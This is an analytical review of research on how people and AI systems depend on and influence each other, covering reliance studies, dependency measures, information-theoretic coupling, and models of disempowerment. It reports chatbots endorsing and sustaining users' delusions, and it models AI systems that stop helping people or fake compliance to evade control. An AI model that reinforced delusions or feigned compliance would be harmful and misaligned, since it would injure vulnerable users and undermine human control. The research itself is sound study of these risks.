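Campagner and colleagues analysed seven sets of medical decisions in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI and then made a final decision. The table shows accuracy, then how often doctors kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they rejected correct advice when their first answer was wrong. The last two percentages come from the study's counts.

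| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Kept right answers | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Colitis severity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |
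| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |

The pairs achieved synergy only in the last three tasks, where the doctors alone were better than the AI. In the other four, the doctors relied on the AI too little. Those who started with the right answer stuck to it at least 85% of the time when the AI disagreed. The doctors lost more by rejecting correct advice, which they did in 59% to 84% of the cases where it would have fixed a mistake. Campagner and colleagues suggest a different explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes, but their own counts fit it less well. Doctors who see the AI's answer before forming their own might rely on it too much.

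Software can also decide whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people. The questions tested knowledge, reading and the detection of deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time. Using the human answer when the AI was less confident raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

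People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect switching between them could have added only 8.9 points to the AI's accuracy. The software achieved very little of that gain because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But they improved mainly by adopting its correct suggestions, and did not improve significantly on questions the AI got wrong.

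There is more room for improvement in some safety-related tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) covers 3,957 items. On 12.7% of them, groups of people were right and the AI was wrong. Always choosing whichever was right would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but the methods tested did not reliably achieve this, and people with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors. The review *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians working with AI did not always do better than the AI alone.

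Dividing a task between the person and the AI may be more promising than having both answer the same question. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs that divided the work came closer to synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this only as a lead for future experiments, because they compared many features of the studies without correcting for multiple comparisons and because experiments with divided work may differ in other ways.

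Some people may also be better than others at working with an AI, whatever their skill at the task. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes an analysis by Riedl and Weidmann in which the ability to work alone and the ability to work with an AI were statistically distinct. People who were better at inferring what others think and know did better with the AI, but no better alone. A translator might be good at spotting what her AI has misunderstood, and a test without the AI would not measure that skill.

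### Four measures of a partnership

A high joint score doesn't show whether the person is keeping her skills. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, therefore propose four measures to use together:

amplification index = (joint score − better solo score) / better solo score

dependency ratio (D) = AI's solo score / joint score

human reliance index = 1 − D

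drift rate = change in the person's unaided score / time between tests

In Di Santi and Florida's example, an engineer looking for the cause of a fault is right 70% of the time alone, the AI 80% and the two together 92%. The amplification index is 0.12/0.80, or 0.15, so the pair achieves synergy. D is 0.87 and the human reliance index is 0.13. As a rough guide, they call a partnership human-dominant if D is below 0.5, balanced from 0.5 to 0.8, and AI-dominated from 0.8 to 1. Above 1, the pair does worse than the AI alone.

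The veteran translator who only edits AI drafts and falls from 80 to 65 in a year has a drift rate of −15 points a year. Di Santi and Florida want designers to raise the joint score only as long as the drift rate doesn't become negative. The beginner who rises from 50 to 60 would meet this condition, even if she would have reached 70 by practising without the AI.

Di Santi and Florida tested the measures only in a computer simulation of 1,000 workers, each with six skills, who faced a series of random tasks. The workers learned nearly 50 times faster from tasks they did alone than from tasks they did with AI, and repeated AI use also reduced their skills. In separate runs, they used the AI always, sometimes or never.

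Workers who always used the AI performed exactly as well as it did and kept very little skill of their own. Under one set of assumptions, those who never used it scored about 27% below the AI, and those who mixed the two approaches scored about 3% below. Di Santi and Florida tried 2,640 combinations of settings, and none produced a positive amplification index.

This was almost inevitable, because Di Santi and Florida had programmed the simulation so that a worker using the AI performed about as well as the AI, whatever the worker's own skill. They then added a bonus that grew with the worker's skill, and 556 of 1,215 runs had a positive amplification index. None of those runs used the most reliable AI, which left the least room for improvement. The simulation shows what follows from these assumptions. Di Santi and Florida say that it does not estimate real rates of skill loss, and it does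 not measure how often real people achieve synergy either.

The drift rate can miss a loss of skill that has already happened. The workers who always used AI ended with very little skill, yet their average drift rate was −0.0004, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers calculated it near the end of each run, when the workers had probably already lost most of the skill they could lose. A translation agency could miss a similar loss if it first tested its staff after five years of AI use and found their scores stable.

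### Why the dependency ratio does not measure dependence

D leaves out how well the person does alone. Suppose two people each score 0.90 with the same AI, which scores 0.85 alone. Without it, one would score 0.80 and the other 0.30.

| Measure | Skilled person | Unskilled person |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| AI alone | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Amplification index | 0.06 | 0.06 |
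| Dependency ratio | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Human reliance index | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Share of joint score lost without the AI | 11% | 67% |

D measures how strong the AI is relative to the pair, so it is the same for both people, although the unskilled one would lose six times as much without the AI. The drift rate doesn't distinguish them either, since each person's unaided score could have stayed the same for years.

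The human reliance index is more useful than its name suggests. It equals the share of the joint score that would disappear if the person left and the AI carried on alone, which is about 6% here. To measure dependence on the AI, we need the corresponding loss when the AI leaves:

share lost without the AI = (joint score − person's solo score) / joint score

This is withdrawal loss as a share of assisted performance. The two shares measure how much the result depends on each side. The skilled person's result depends 11% on the AI and 6% on her, so either would perform fairly well alone. The unskilled person's result depends 67% on the AI and 6% on her.

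D can also be far too low. In a version of Norman Angell's leaky boat, a man rows while an AI-controlled pump keeps the boat afloat. The pump alone would never get the boat to shore, so its solo score is 0 and D is 0, which counts as human-dominant. Yet the man would drown without the pump. The journey would fail completely if either stopped, so each loss is 100% and the two add up to 200%. These losses measure how much the result depends on each side, but they aren't shares of the credit.

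The seven medical tasks show the problem in real data. D is between 0.88 and 1.07 in all of them, so even the three tasks where the doctors alone did better than the AI would count as AI-dominated under Di Santi and Florida's scheme. But judging by the doctors' first answers, losing the AI would have lowered the joint score in those three tasks by only 2% to 11%.

### Own control, partner control and joint control

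All these measures compare working together with working alone. The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut took a different approach in interdependence theory, which describes how two people affect each other while they interact. They divided the variation in a person's outcomes into three parts. Own control is the effect of her own actions, whatever her partner does. Partner control is the effect of her partner's actions, whatever she does. Joint control is the effect of how their actions combine.

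Suppose the translator can either give her AI a glossary or not, and the AI can either draft carefully or produce a quick draft that ignores any glossary. She rates how good each combination is for her from 0 to 10.

| | AI drafts carefully | AI drafts quickly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She supplies a glossary | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| She supplies none | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Supplying a glossary puts her average result 1 point above the overall average of 4, and leaving it out puts it 1 point below, so own control is 1. The AI's behaviour moves the average result 2 points up or down, so partner control is 2. If these effects added up, a glossary and a careful draft would give 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. The actual result is 8. The extra point is joint control, which arises because the glossary helps only when the AI drafts carefully.

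To compare the three effects, we square them, which gives 1, 4 and 1. These add up to 6, the variance of the four results, so the AI's behaviour explains 4/6, or two-thirds, of the variation. The translator's own choice explains one-sixth, and so does the way the two combine.

Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, used the same three parts to measure how much departments in a company depend on each other:

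index of dependence = (partner control² + joint control²) / (own control² + partner control² + joint control²)

The index runs from 0, when only a person's own actions affect her outcomes, to 1, when her own actions make no difference by themselves. The translator's index is 5/6, or 0.83. In one of Victor and Blackburn's examples, a sales manager who earns a reward only if the credit manager approves an order has an index of 1. (They give the credit manager's index as 0.33, but their formula yields 0.20. They seem to have forgotten to square the effects.)

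The calculation above treats all four combinations as equally common, but the result depends heavily on how often each occurs. If the AI drafts carefully nine days out of ten and the translator independently supplies a glossary half the time, her own choice explains 64% of the variation and the AI's behaviour only 29%. Researchers can use equal weighting to estimate how much the AI could affect her results, and the actual frequencies to estimate how much it usually does. They could measure the effects by randomly varying both the glossary and the AI's drafting method.

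The index measures how much the AI affects her while she uses it, so a high index also doesn't mean that she would lose much by leaving. If a rival system would reliably give her a result of 7, she could switch and be better off on average, even though her index with the current AI is 0.83.

The index also does not show whether the two sides want the same thing. Victor and Blackburn describe two orders on which each manager's outcomes depend twice as much on their own decision as on the other manager's. Both managers want to approve the order from a reliable customer, but when the customer is doubtful, the sales manager wants to approve and the credit manager wants to refuse. The index is 0.20 for both managers on both orders.

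To find out whether the dependence is mutual, researchers would also need a table of outcomes for the AI. An AI system has no obvious equivalent of the translator's ratings, so they would have to substitute something such as the score its developer trained it to raise or the income of the company that runs it. The choice could change the answer, because a glossary might raise the system's score without noticeably changing the company's income.

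The table also treats the two actions as separate choices. In practice, a translator who gets quick drafts three days in a row may stop supplying a glossary, and an AI that remembers her earlier corrections may draft differently next time.

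## How closely the behaviour of person and AI is linked

A translator and her AI are coupled if what each does next depends partly on what the other did before. To measure how strongly they are coupled, researchers have to follow both over time instead of looking at a single decision.

### Who can do each part of a task

The first step is to find the places in a task where the person or the AI can affect the other's work. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for doing this when people work with robots, called interdependence analysis. It splits a task into subtasks and lists who can do each one, who can support them, and whether the support is required or optional. The table applies this method to a translator who uses an AI agent to produce a manual for an electric drill.

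| Subtask | Who does it | Who can support, and how | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the client's preferred terms | Translator | AI lists terms from old manuals | Optional |
| Draft the text | Translator | AI suggests wording | Optional |
| Draft the text | AI | Translator supplies the preferred terms | Required |
| Check the safety warnings | Translator | AI flags numbers that differ from the original | Optional |
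| Lay out the pages | AI | Translator points out mistakes | Optional |

Drafting appears twice in the table because either the translator or the AI can do it. The translator can draft without the AI, but the AI can't use the client's preferred terms unless she supplies them. If her skill fades, the AI's support for her own drafting could change from optional to required, so the table would be worth filling in again each year.

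The table lists what the translator and the AI could do for each other, but they may not do it. For example, the AI might flag suspicious numbers in every manual while the translator ignores every flag. To find out how strongly their behaviour is linked, we need a record of what both did.

### Mutual information and transfer entropy

Information theory offers two measures for such a record. Both use entropy, which is uncertainty in bits:

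entropy H = −(sum of p × log2 p over all possible outcomes)

A choice that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information, on which empowerment is also based, is the overlap between two entropies:

mutual information = H(her choice) + H(AI's suggestion) − H(both together)

If the translator and the AI each say yes half the time and always agree, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If their answers are unrelated, it gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. The result is the same whether she copies the AI or the AI copies her, because swapping them doesn't change the formula.

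Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy to show direction. It measures how much better we can predict one side's next action if we know the other side's past as well as its own. The simplest version, given in *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), looks back one step:

transfer entropy from AI to person = H(her next choice, given her last choice) − H(her next choice, given her last choice and the AI's last suggestion)

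Suppose the AI suggests yes or no at random each day, and the translator does the next day whatever it suggested.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's suggestion | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Her choice | – | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Her last choice doesn't help us predict her next one, so we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Knowing the AI's last suggestion removes all of that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from the AI to her is 1 bit. The transfer entropy from her to the AI is 0, because the AI's suggestions are random whatever she does. Mutual information between suggestions and choices on the same day is also 0, even though she follows every suggestion, because she follows each one a day late.

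Now suppose she departs from the suggestion one time in ten, at random. The uncertainty that remains is:

−0.9 × log2(0.9) − 0.1 × log2(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

That leaves a transfer entropy of about 0.53 bits. Almost half the information has gone, although she still follows 90% of the suggestions.

Transfer entropy measures how much the AI's suggestions help predict a person's choices, not whether she follows them. A translator who always does the opposite of what the AI suggests also scores 1 bit, because her choices are just as predictable. If the AI's suggestion were yes every day and she always followed it, the score would be 0, because her choices would never vary. A low score therefore doesn't prove that she is independent of the AI.

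### How a shared cause can look like influence

Two series can share information without any influence between them. If the translator and the AI both happen to alternate between yes and no, anyone who knows one answer can work out the other, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Their transfer entropy is 0, because each one's own last answer is enough to predict its next. Schreiber found the same pattern in a simulated chain of units that had settled into a two-step cycle, where neighbouring units shared 1 bit of information but exchanged none.

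Transfer entropy can also mislead if an outside factor affects the person and the AI at different times. Suppose an agency announces at random each day whether it has urgent work. The AI reads the announcement at once and, if there is urgent work, suggests working late the next day. The translator sees the announcement a day later and acts on it, without opening the AI's suggestions. The transfer entropy from the AI to her is again 1 bit, the same as if she were copying the AI.

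Schreiber corrects for a known common cause by adding it to what we already know in both halves of the formula. Here that correctly lowers the score to 0. But the score would also be 0 if the translator never saw the announcement and relied entirely on the AI, because the AI's suggestion adds no information beyond the announcement it repeats. The records would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart would require changing the AI's suggestion while keeping the agency's announcement the same.

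### A model of a person, an AI and their surroundings

In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) applied these measures to a model of a person, an AI and the environment the person works in. In their scenario, the person can learn from the environment, which takes effort, or ask the AI, which is easy but less likely to produce a good answer. The AI gets its information about the environment only through her prompts. As she asks the AI more often, she becomes less efficient at dealing with the environment directly. Learning from it then takes more effort, so she asks the AI even more.

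Instead of phoning a client, for example, the translator might ask the AI what he would prefer. After a year she knows him less well, so a call takes longer and feels more awkward. In the last stage of the scenario, person and AI are inseparable. The AI gains information while the person loses the ability to work effectively without it. Hu-Bolz and Stovold compare this to a parasitic relationship.

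They also wanted to know whether such a pair could count as a single individual. They took their definition from Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, who define an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. This allows for ant colonies and other individuals that have no skin or membrane around them. Krakauer and colleagues propose three measures:

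organismal individuality = information that a system's present state gives about its next state

colonial individuality = the same information, once we know the present state of the surroundings

environmental determination = information that the surroundings add about the system's next state, once we know its present state

The last of these is the one-step transfer entropy from the surroundings to the system.

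The translator who copies random suggestions scores 0 on the organismal measure, because her choice today doesn't help predict her choice tomorrow. The AI alone also scores 0. Together they score 1 bit, because today's suggestion determines tomorrow's choice. The suggestion counts as outside influence when we measure only her, but as information the pair carries forward when we measure both.

*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* describes an individual as a system that predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and whose prediction gets worse if anything is added. The translator and her AI pass the first half of this test even though one of them is effectively tossing a coin. Krakauer and colleagues' basic measures cannot test the second half on their own, because their organismal and colonial scores never fall as the system grows.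 Adding the translator's clients, her street and her city could not lower the pair's score. Krakauer and colleagues point out that finding a precise boundary requires a penalty for size.

A later proposal, *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), measures how separate two individuals are by intervening on them. Comparing contents can't tell two exact copies of an object apart, because they have the same content. By this measure, a person and an AI would not count as one individual just because their answers matched.

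### What the simulation found

The simulation is much simpler than the scenario. Each part has only two states: the person knows the task well or doesn't, the AI is strong or weak, and the environment is complex or simple. Hu-Bolz and Stovold chose weights that set how strongly each part affects the others, and the simulated person learned by trial and error which kind of prompt worked. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

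In the full three-part model, mutual information between person and AI generally fell during the interaction. It stayed high when the AI had a strong influence on the person but changed slowly. Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret the high values as a sign that the two were operating as a cohesive unit. However, their mutual information compares the person with the AI, while Krakauer and colleagues' test compares a system's past with its future. Hu-Bolz and Stovold don't report the past-future comparison for the pair, so they have shown strong coupling, but not that the two form an individual.

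The settings for the run labelled parasitic put the AI's influence on the person close to zero and make the AI's state depend strongly on its own past. Transfer entropy was high from person to AI and almost zero in the other direction, which follows largely from these settings. The result also fits the scenario badly, because a person can't be losing her abilities to an AI that barely affects her.

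The simulation also leaves out the loop in which avoiding the environment makes it harder to consult, which leads the person to avoid it more. Hu-Bolz and Stovold acknowledge that they have not calibrated the model with real data, and they plan user studies. One way to test the loop would be to measure how long translators take to settle a question with a client themselves, before and after several months of AI use, and compare them with translators who don't use AI.

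### Coupling in real conversations

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how ChatGPT and its users adapt to each other's wording. The data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, with up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. The score is a difference between two probabilities:

convergence = chance that a reply contains a feature if the previous message did − chance that any reply contains it

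The features were common nouns and classes of small words, such as pronouns and prepositions. The table gives the average scores for English. The last row comes from everyday conversations and technical support chats between people.

| Who adapts to whom | Small words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to other people | 0.020 to 0.036 | 0.103 to 0.132 |

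Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to one another, and ChatGPT adapted to them two to three times as much. Neither side consistently adapted more as the conversation went on. The adaptation score doesn't account for what a person has already said. Someone who asks about visas and mentions them again in the next message may seem to be copying ChatGPT when she is just keeping to her topic. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

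People can pick up an AI's wording without adopting its beliefs. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied beliefs directly in 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people, recruited mainly through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was sentient. The researchers then estimated how earlier messages changed the odds that the next one would endorse a delusion.

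A model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot did not influence the person. The table shows how many turns the effect of one message took to halve. It also shows the average combined influence of all earlier messages, converted from the paper's logarithmic scale.

| Influence | Turns for one message's effect to halve | Average effect on the odds |
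|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on person | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| Person on own later messages | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from the person had the strongest immediate effect, but that effect faded fastest. The chatbot's own earlier messages did most to keep delusions going. Mehta and colleagues therefore want safety tests to check whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

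This is the best direct evidence so far of two-way influence between people and chatbots, but it rests on earlier messages predicting later ones. An unrecorded cause, such as a worsening illness, could have affected the conversations. The labelling could also have created some of the apparent link, because the language model was given the three preceding messages with each one it labelled. A delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the person's next message look more delusional than it was. Most of the 19 people had sought help for harm, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary users.

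### Testing what causes what

To calculate transfer entropy for the translator, researchers would need a time-stamped record of each suggestion and of what she did next, including cases where the AI suggested nothing. They would also need to know what else she and the AI were responding to, such as deadlines and messages from clients. The record would have to be long, because unrelated series can look linked by chance. For two unrelated yes-or-no series of 1,000 choices, a calculation that uses the previous three steps of each would typically give about 0.04 bits instead of zero. Researchers can estimate this false signal by shuffling the suggestions, and then subtract it.

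Even a perfect record would not rule out every shared cause, so researchers also need to change what the AI does. Mehta and colleagues could not ethically do this with delusions, but researchers can do it with milder influences. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media, as in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. Some people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured social media, some used one that criticised it, and a control group wrote without an assistant.

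People wrote more about the topics their assistant kept suggesting. Those with the critical assistant, for example, wrote more about addiction and bullying. On average, about 31% of the text in AI-assisted essays came directly from the AI. The shift in topics remained even when the researchers accounted for this text, so the AI had also influenced what people wrote in their own words.

Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had used the same kind of assistant. These writers generally felt in full control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they hadn't chosen which ideas the AI suggested. Some who disagreed with a suggestion wrote a counter-argument to it, so the suggestion still determined their topic, just as the AI still influences the translator who always does the opposite.

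A similar experiment with the translator could use pairs of renderings that experts consider equally good. The software would recommend one of each pair at random. If she picked the recommended one 70% of the time instead of 50%, the recommendation must have caused the difference, since no client or deadline could affect the software's random choice. This influence is only about 0.12 bits. To test her influence on the AI, researchers could rerun a conversation from the same point with one of her messages changed, and compare the replies. They would need several reruns of each version, because an AI can answer the same message differently each time.

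### Strong coupling without lost autonomy

A person may want strong coupling. Suppose the translator tells her AI to look up each client's preferred terms, and she uses whatever it finds. Her choices closely follow the AI's output, but they also carry out her own decision to respect her clients' wishes.

Research on counselling also suggests that coupling can be a sign of good help. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,300 real peer-support chats with conversations written by AI. They measured how much the supporter's behaviour improved predictions of the other person's distress at the next turn, beyond what that person's current distress predicted. In the real chats, the supporter's strategy, such as asking a question or offering reassurance, added 0.039 bits, and the supporter's emotion added 0.019. Both amounts are small, since the entropy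 of the three-level distress measure could be as high as 1.58 bits. But the link with the supporter's emotion was weaker in all eight sets of AI-written conversations.

In many AI-written conversations, the supporter moves through fixed stages while the other person's distress eases, whether or not either responds to the other. To remove the effect of this shared schedule, Gong and colleagues compared only turns from the same fifth of a conversation. When they told GPT-4o to make the two speakers respond to each other more closely, the link with strategy rose only from 0.007 to 0.013 bits.

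In other settings, more influence may be a bad sign. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) estimated transfer entropy from text by having a language model predict each speaker's words with and without access to what the other speaker had said. The study covered motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the client is supposed to find her own reasons to change. Transfer entropy from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token (a word or part of a word) in 23 poor sessions and 0.76 in 110 good ones. Gong and colleagues describe these sessions as performed demonstrations, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

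Goodall and colleagues also analysed 300 conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity. The information flow averaged 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 in the other direction. They suggest applying the method to conversations between people and AI. A similar imbalance would show that the AI was leading the exchange, though a student who has asked for a lesson may want that.

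A better sign of autonomy is whether coupling weakens when the AI's suggestions are bad. Suppose the translator follows 95% of good suggestions and 50% of bad ones. If the suggestions are evenly split between yes and no, her choices share about 0.71 bits of information with each good suggestion and none with the bad ones. An average over all suggestions would hide this difference, so researchers would need to plant some bad suggestions, as in the experiments on reliance, and measure the two kinds separately.

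Researchers could also ask the person to work without the AI's suggestions, or against them, for a week. If she can, the link between her behaviour and the AI's is at least partly under her control, though this wouldn't show whether her values have drifted towards the AI's.

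## Why voluntary dependence grows, and which side can leave

A translator who can manage a week without her AI may still be unable to give it up permanently. She can become this dependent without anyone forcing her, through choices by her, her rivals and her clients that each made sense at the time.

### How reasonable choices add up

Suppose agencies pay $30 a page, and the translator finishes 100 pages a month without AI or 150 with it. Her rivals adopt AI for the same reason she does, and once translation is plentiful, agencies cut the rate to $20. She practises less, so her output without AI falls to 85 pages a month. Finally, the agencies move all their work to a platform that requires AI. The table shows her monthly income at each stage, ignoring what the AI costs.

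| Stage | With AI | Without AI | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| She adopts AI first | $4,500 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Rivals adopt it and the rate falls | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Her unaided output falls | $3,000 | $1,700 | $1,300 |
| Agencies require AI | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |

In the third row, the AI is no better than before, but it is worth $300 a month more to her because her own ability has fallen. She therefore has more reason to use it, and gets still less practice. By the last row, she earns what she earned before AI, and would lose all of it if she stopped using AI. Other people have gained, since agencies now pay a third less per page. The change may be good for society even though it has weakened her position.

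*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes similar pressures across the economy. Companies that keep close human oversight may lose business to faster ones that don't. Firms and students also have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment. Those skills can then become scarce before AI has replaced them. If universities close their translation courses now, an agency that wants to return to human translators in ten years may find few to hire. And as more culture and conversation pass through AI, people who avoid it may lose touch with everyone else. Some activities could come to require AI, much as court cases require lawyers.

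Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives that these pressures exist, but do not measure how strong they are. Some workers already seem to find AI hard to avoid, such as the developers who declined to join METR's experiment. But when Italy blocked ChatGPT, developers there could use rival tools. Heavy use leads to lock-in, where people would lose too much by leaving even if they want to, only if the alternatives are poor.

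### Who has power over whom

In Emerson's theory, one party's power over another is the amount of resistance it could overcome, whether or not it ever tries. At the third stage in the table, a company that was the only supplier of AI could raise the fee it charges the translator by almost $1,300 a month before she would be better off giving up AI. She would then keep little more than $1,700, far less than she earned before AI. If a rival sold an equally good system at the old price, the company couldn't raise its fee at all.

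Emerson calls the difference between two parties' power over each other a power advantage. An AI company loses one subscription if a user leaves, so it has a large advantage over her as long as it has no rivals.

The weaker party can respond by changing her values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less, which Emerson calls cost reduction. If the platform imposes a flat house style that the translator dislikes, she may gradually come to prefer it. Her working day becomes more pleasant, but she remains just as exposed to the next demand. Dependence could also lead in this way to the unnoticed change of values that worries Buijsman and colleagues.

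Emerson's theory describes four ways to reduce the imbalance itself. The translator can care less about what the AI gives her, perhaps by moving to work that pays for quality over speed. She can find other ways to get it, for example by keeping up her unaided skill. She can make the company value her more by supplying corrections that improve its system. Or she can join with other translators so that the company can't simply get its corrections from someone else.

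It matters whether people bargain as a group, because an AI can depend on people in general without depending on anyone in particular. Aydin Mohseni proves a version of this in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. If several identical groups can supply something an AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. In a worked example, a small group that controls something irreplaceable stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier. Restricting the supply of computer chips might therefore give power over AI to whoever controls the chips without protecting anyone else.

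### How much independence people would keep

If people usually do better by relying on AI, their only reason to stay independent is that AI occasionally fails. In an appendix to their model of human and AI populations, Lo and Zhao calculate how much independence would survive. In each generation, a person either maintains the ability to manage without AI or relies on it. In normal times, those who rely on it have one child each, and independence reduces this by a fraction c. With probability p, AI fails for the whole generation, and then only independent people have children.

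Each family line passes on a tendency to stay independent, so that on average a share f of its members do. Good and bad generations multiply, which means that the line with the highest average logarithm of growth wins in the long run:

average log growth = p × log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) × log(1 − cf)

This is highest where its slope with respect to f is zero:

p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf)

Multiplying out and cancelling gives f = p/c, or 100% if p is larger than c. If AI fails in 1% of generations and the penalty for independence is 20%, the winning share is 0.01/0.20, or 5%. The next table compares this share with others.

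| Independent share | Growth factor, normal generation | Growth factor, AI failure | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.998 | 0.008 | 0.951 |
| 5% | 0.990 | 0.040 | 0.959 |
| 20% | 0.960 | 0.160 | 0.943 |
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.893 |

A line with no independent members grows fastest until the first failure wipes it out. A line with 50% independent members survives failures best, but grows so slowly in normal times that it falls behind.

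The share of independent people that is best for growth may be far too small to control AI. Lo and Zhao assume that people can punish AI systems that only copy themselves, and that the punishment is proportional to the share of people who are independent. In their example, a fully independent population could cut the growth of such systems by 50%, while helping people reduces an AI system's growth by 20%. Helping is therefore the better strategy for an AI system only if the punishment is above 20%, which requires more than 40% of people to be independent. If 5% are independent, the punishment is 2.5%, an eighth of that threshold. This assumes that people can always tell which systems are helpful. If they can't, very strong punishment may instead favour systems that fake compliance or evade control.

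In the model, a more reliable AI is also harder to control, because rarer failures leave people less reason to stay independent. Suppose independence puts people at a 30% disadvantage and each generation of AI systems has a 1% chance of failing. Selection then preserves enough human independence if at least 13 AI generations fit into one human generation. If the chance of failure is 0.2%, at least 64 AI generations must fit.

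These results depend on the assumption that everyone who relies on AI has no children during a failure. If they still had 4% of their usual number of children, the winning share in the 1% and 20% example would drop from 5% to zero. The result for control also depends on every independent person contributing equally to control. In practice, a few thousand engineers and inspectors who can work without AI might matter more than millions of people who can write their own letters.

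The time scale is another weakness, because selection among human families takes centuries while AI changes within months. The formula may describe companies better, since they can fail or copy a rival within a few years, but Lo and Zhao did not model companies. People can also decide to keep more independence than selection favours, and Lo and Zhao conclude that institutions may have to make sure they do.

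### Protection while AI needs people

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. The main part of Lo and Zhao's model tests this idea. Some AI instances help people, which slows their own growth, and others put everything into copying themselves. When a shared failure hits a family of AI systems, people can choose to restore the helpful ones, so helping works like insurance for the family. If the chance of failure is 5% per AI generation, helping reduces an instance's growth by 10%, and people judge perfectly which systems to restore, selection favours a family in which half of the instances help. That share is again the chance of failure divided by the growth lost to protection.

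The insurance loses its value if people often restore the wrong systems, or if AI systems can restore themselves. It also weakens when the AI population grows too large for people to restore. People may also stop choosing carefully, because whoever checks the systems has to do the work while everyone shares the benefit.

Even when selection favours some help, people may need more than they get. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of assumptions about failures, costs, people's accuracy and how much help people need to survive. AI gave enough help in only 2.4% of them. Making all four kinds of assumption more favourable raised the figure to 99.7%. Under the original assumptions, it rose to as much as 36.4% when people also gave helpful systems extra resources in normal times. Nobody knows the true values, so Lo and Zhao warn against reading any of these percentages as the probability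 of a good future. But the results do show that Butler's idea is sensitive to its assumptions. If AI systems could do even a tenth as much restoring as people, selection favoured no help at all in 95% of the original combinations.

In this model, AI that can't restore itself is safer for people, even if it gives them little help. As the human population declines, people restore fewer AI systems, so the AI population shrinks and does less harm. Such AI therefore can't drive people to extinction.

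AI systems can also stay helpful for a time after the conditions that made them helpful have ended. In three simulated cases, people restricted unhelpful systems and then lifted the restrictions. During the first human generation afterwards, at least 87% of AI instances were still helpful on average. In the long run the shares fell to 48%, 38% and 20%, and people could not survive at 20%.

Mohseni treats the relationship between people and AI as a bargain. An AI that doesn't care about people gives up resources only to keep its own output high. If it would lose 40% of its output without them, it will give up at most 40% of its resources. The share people need depends on how productive the AI makes those resources. If it makes them four times as productive, people need 25% of them, by Mohseni's formula, to be as well off as before AI. An AI that would lose 40% of its output without people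 can give up that 25% and still gain, but one that would lose only 20% can't.

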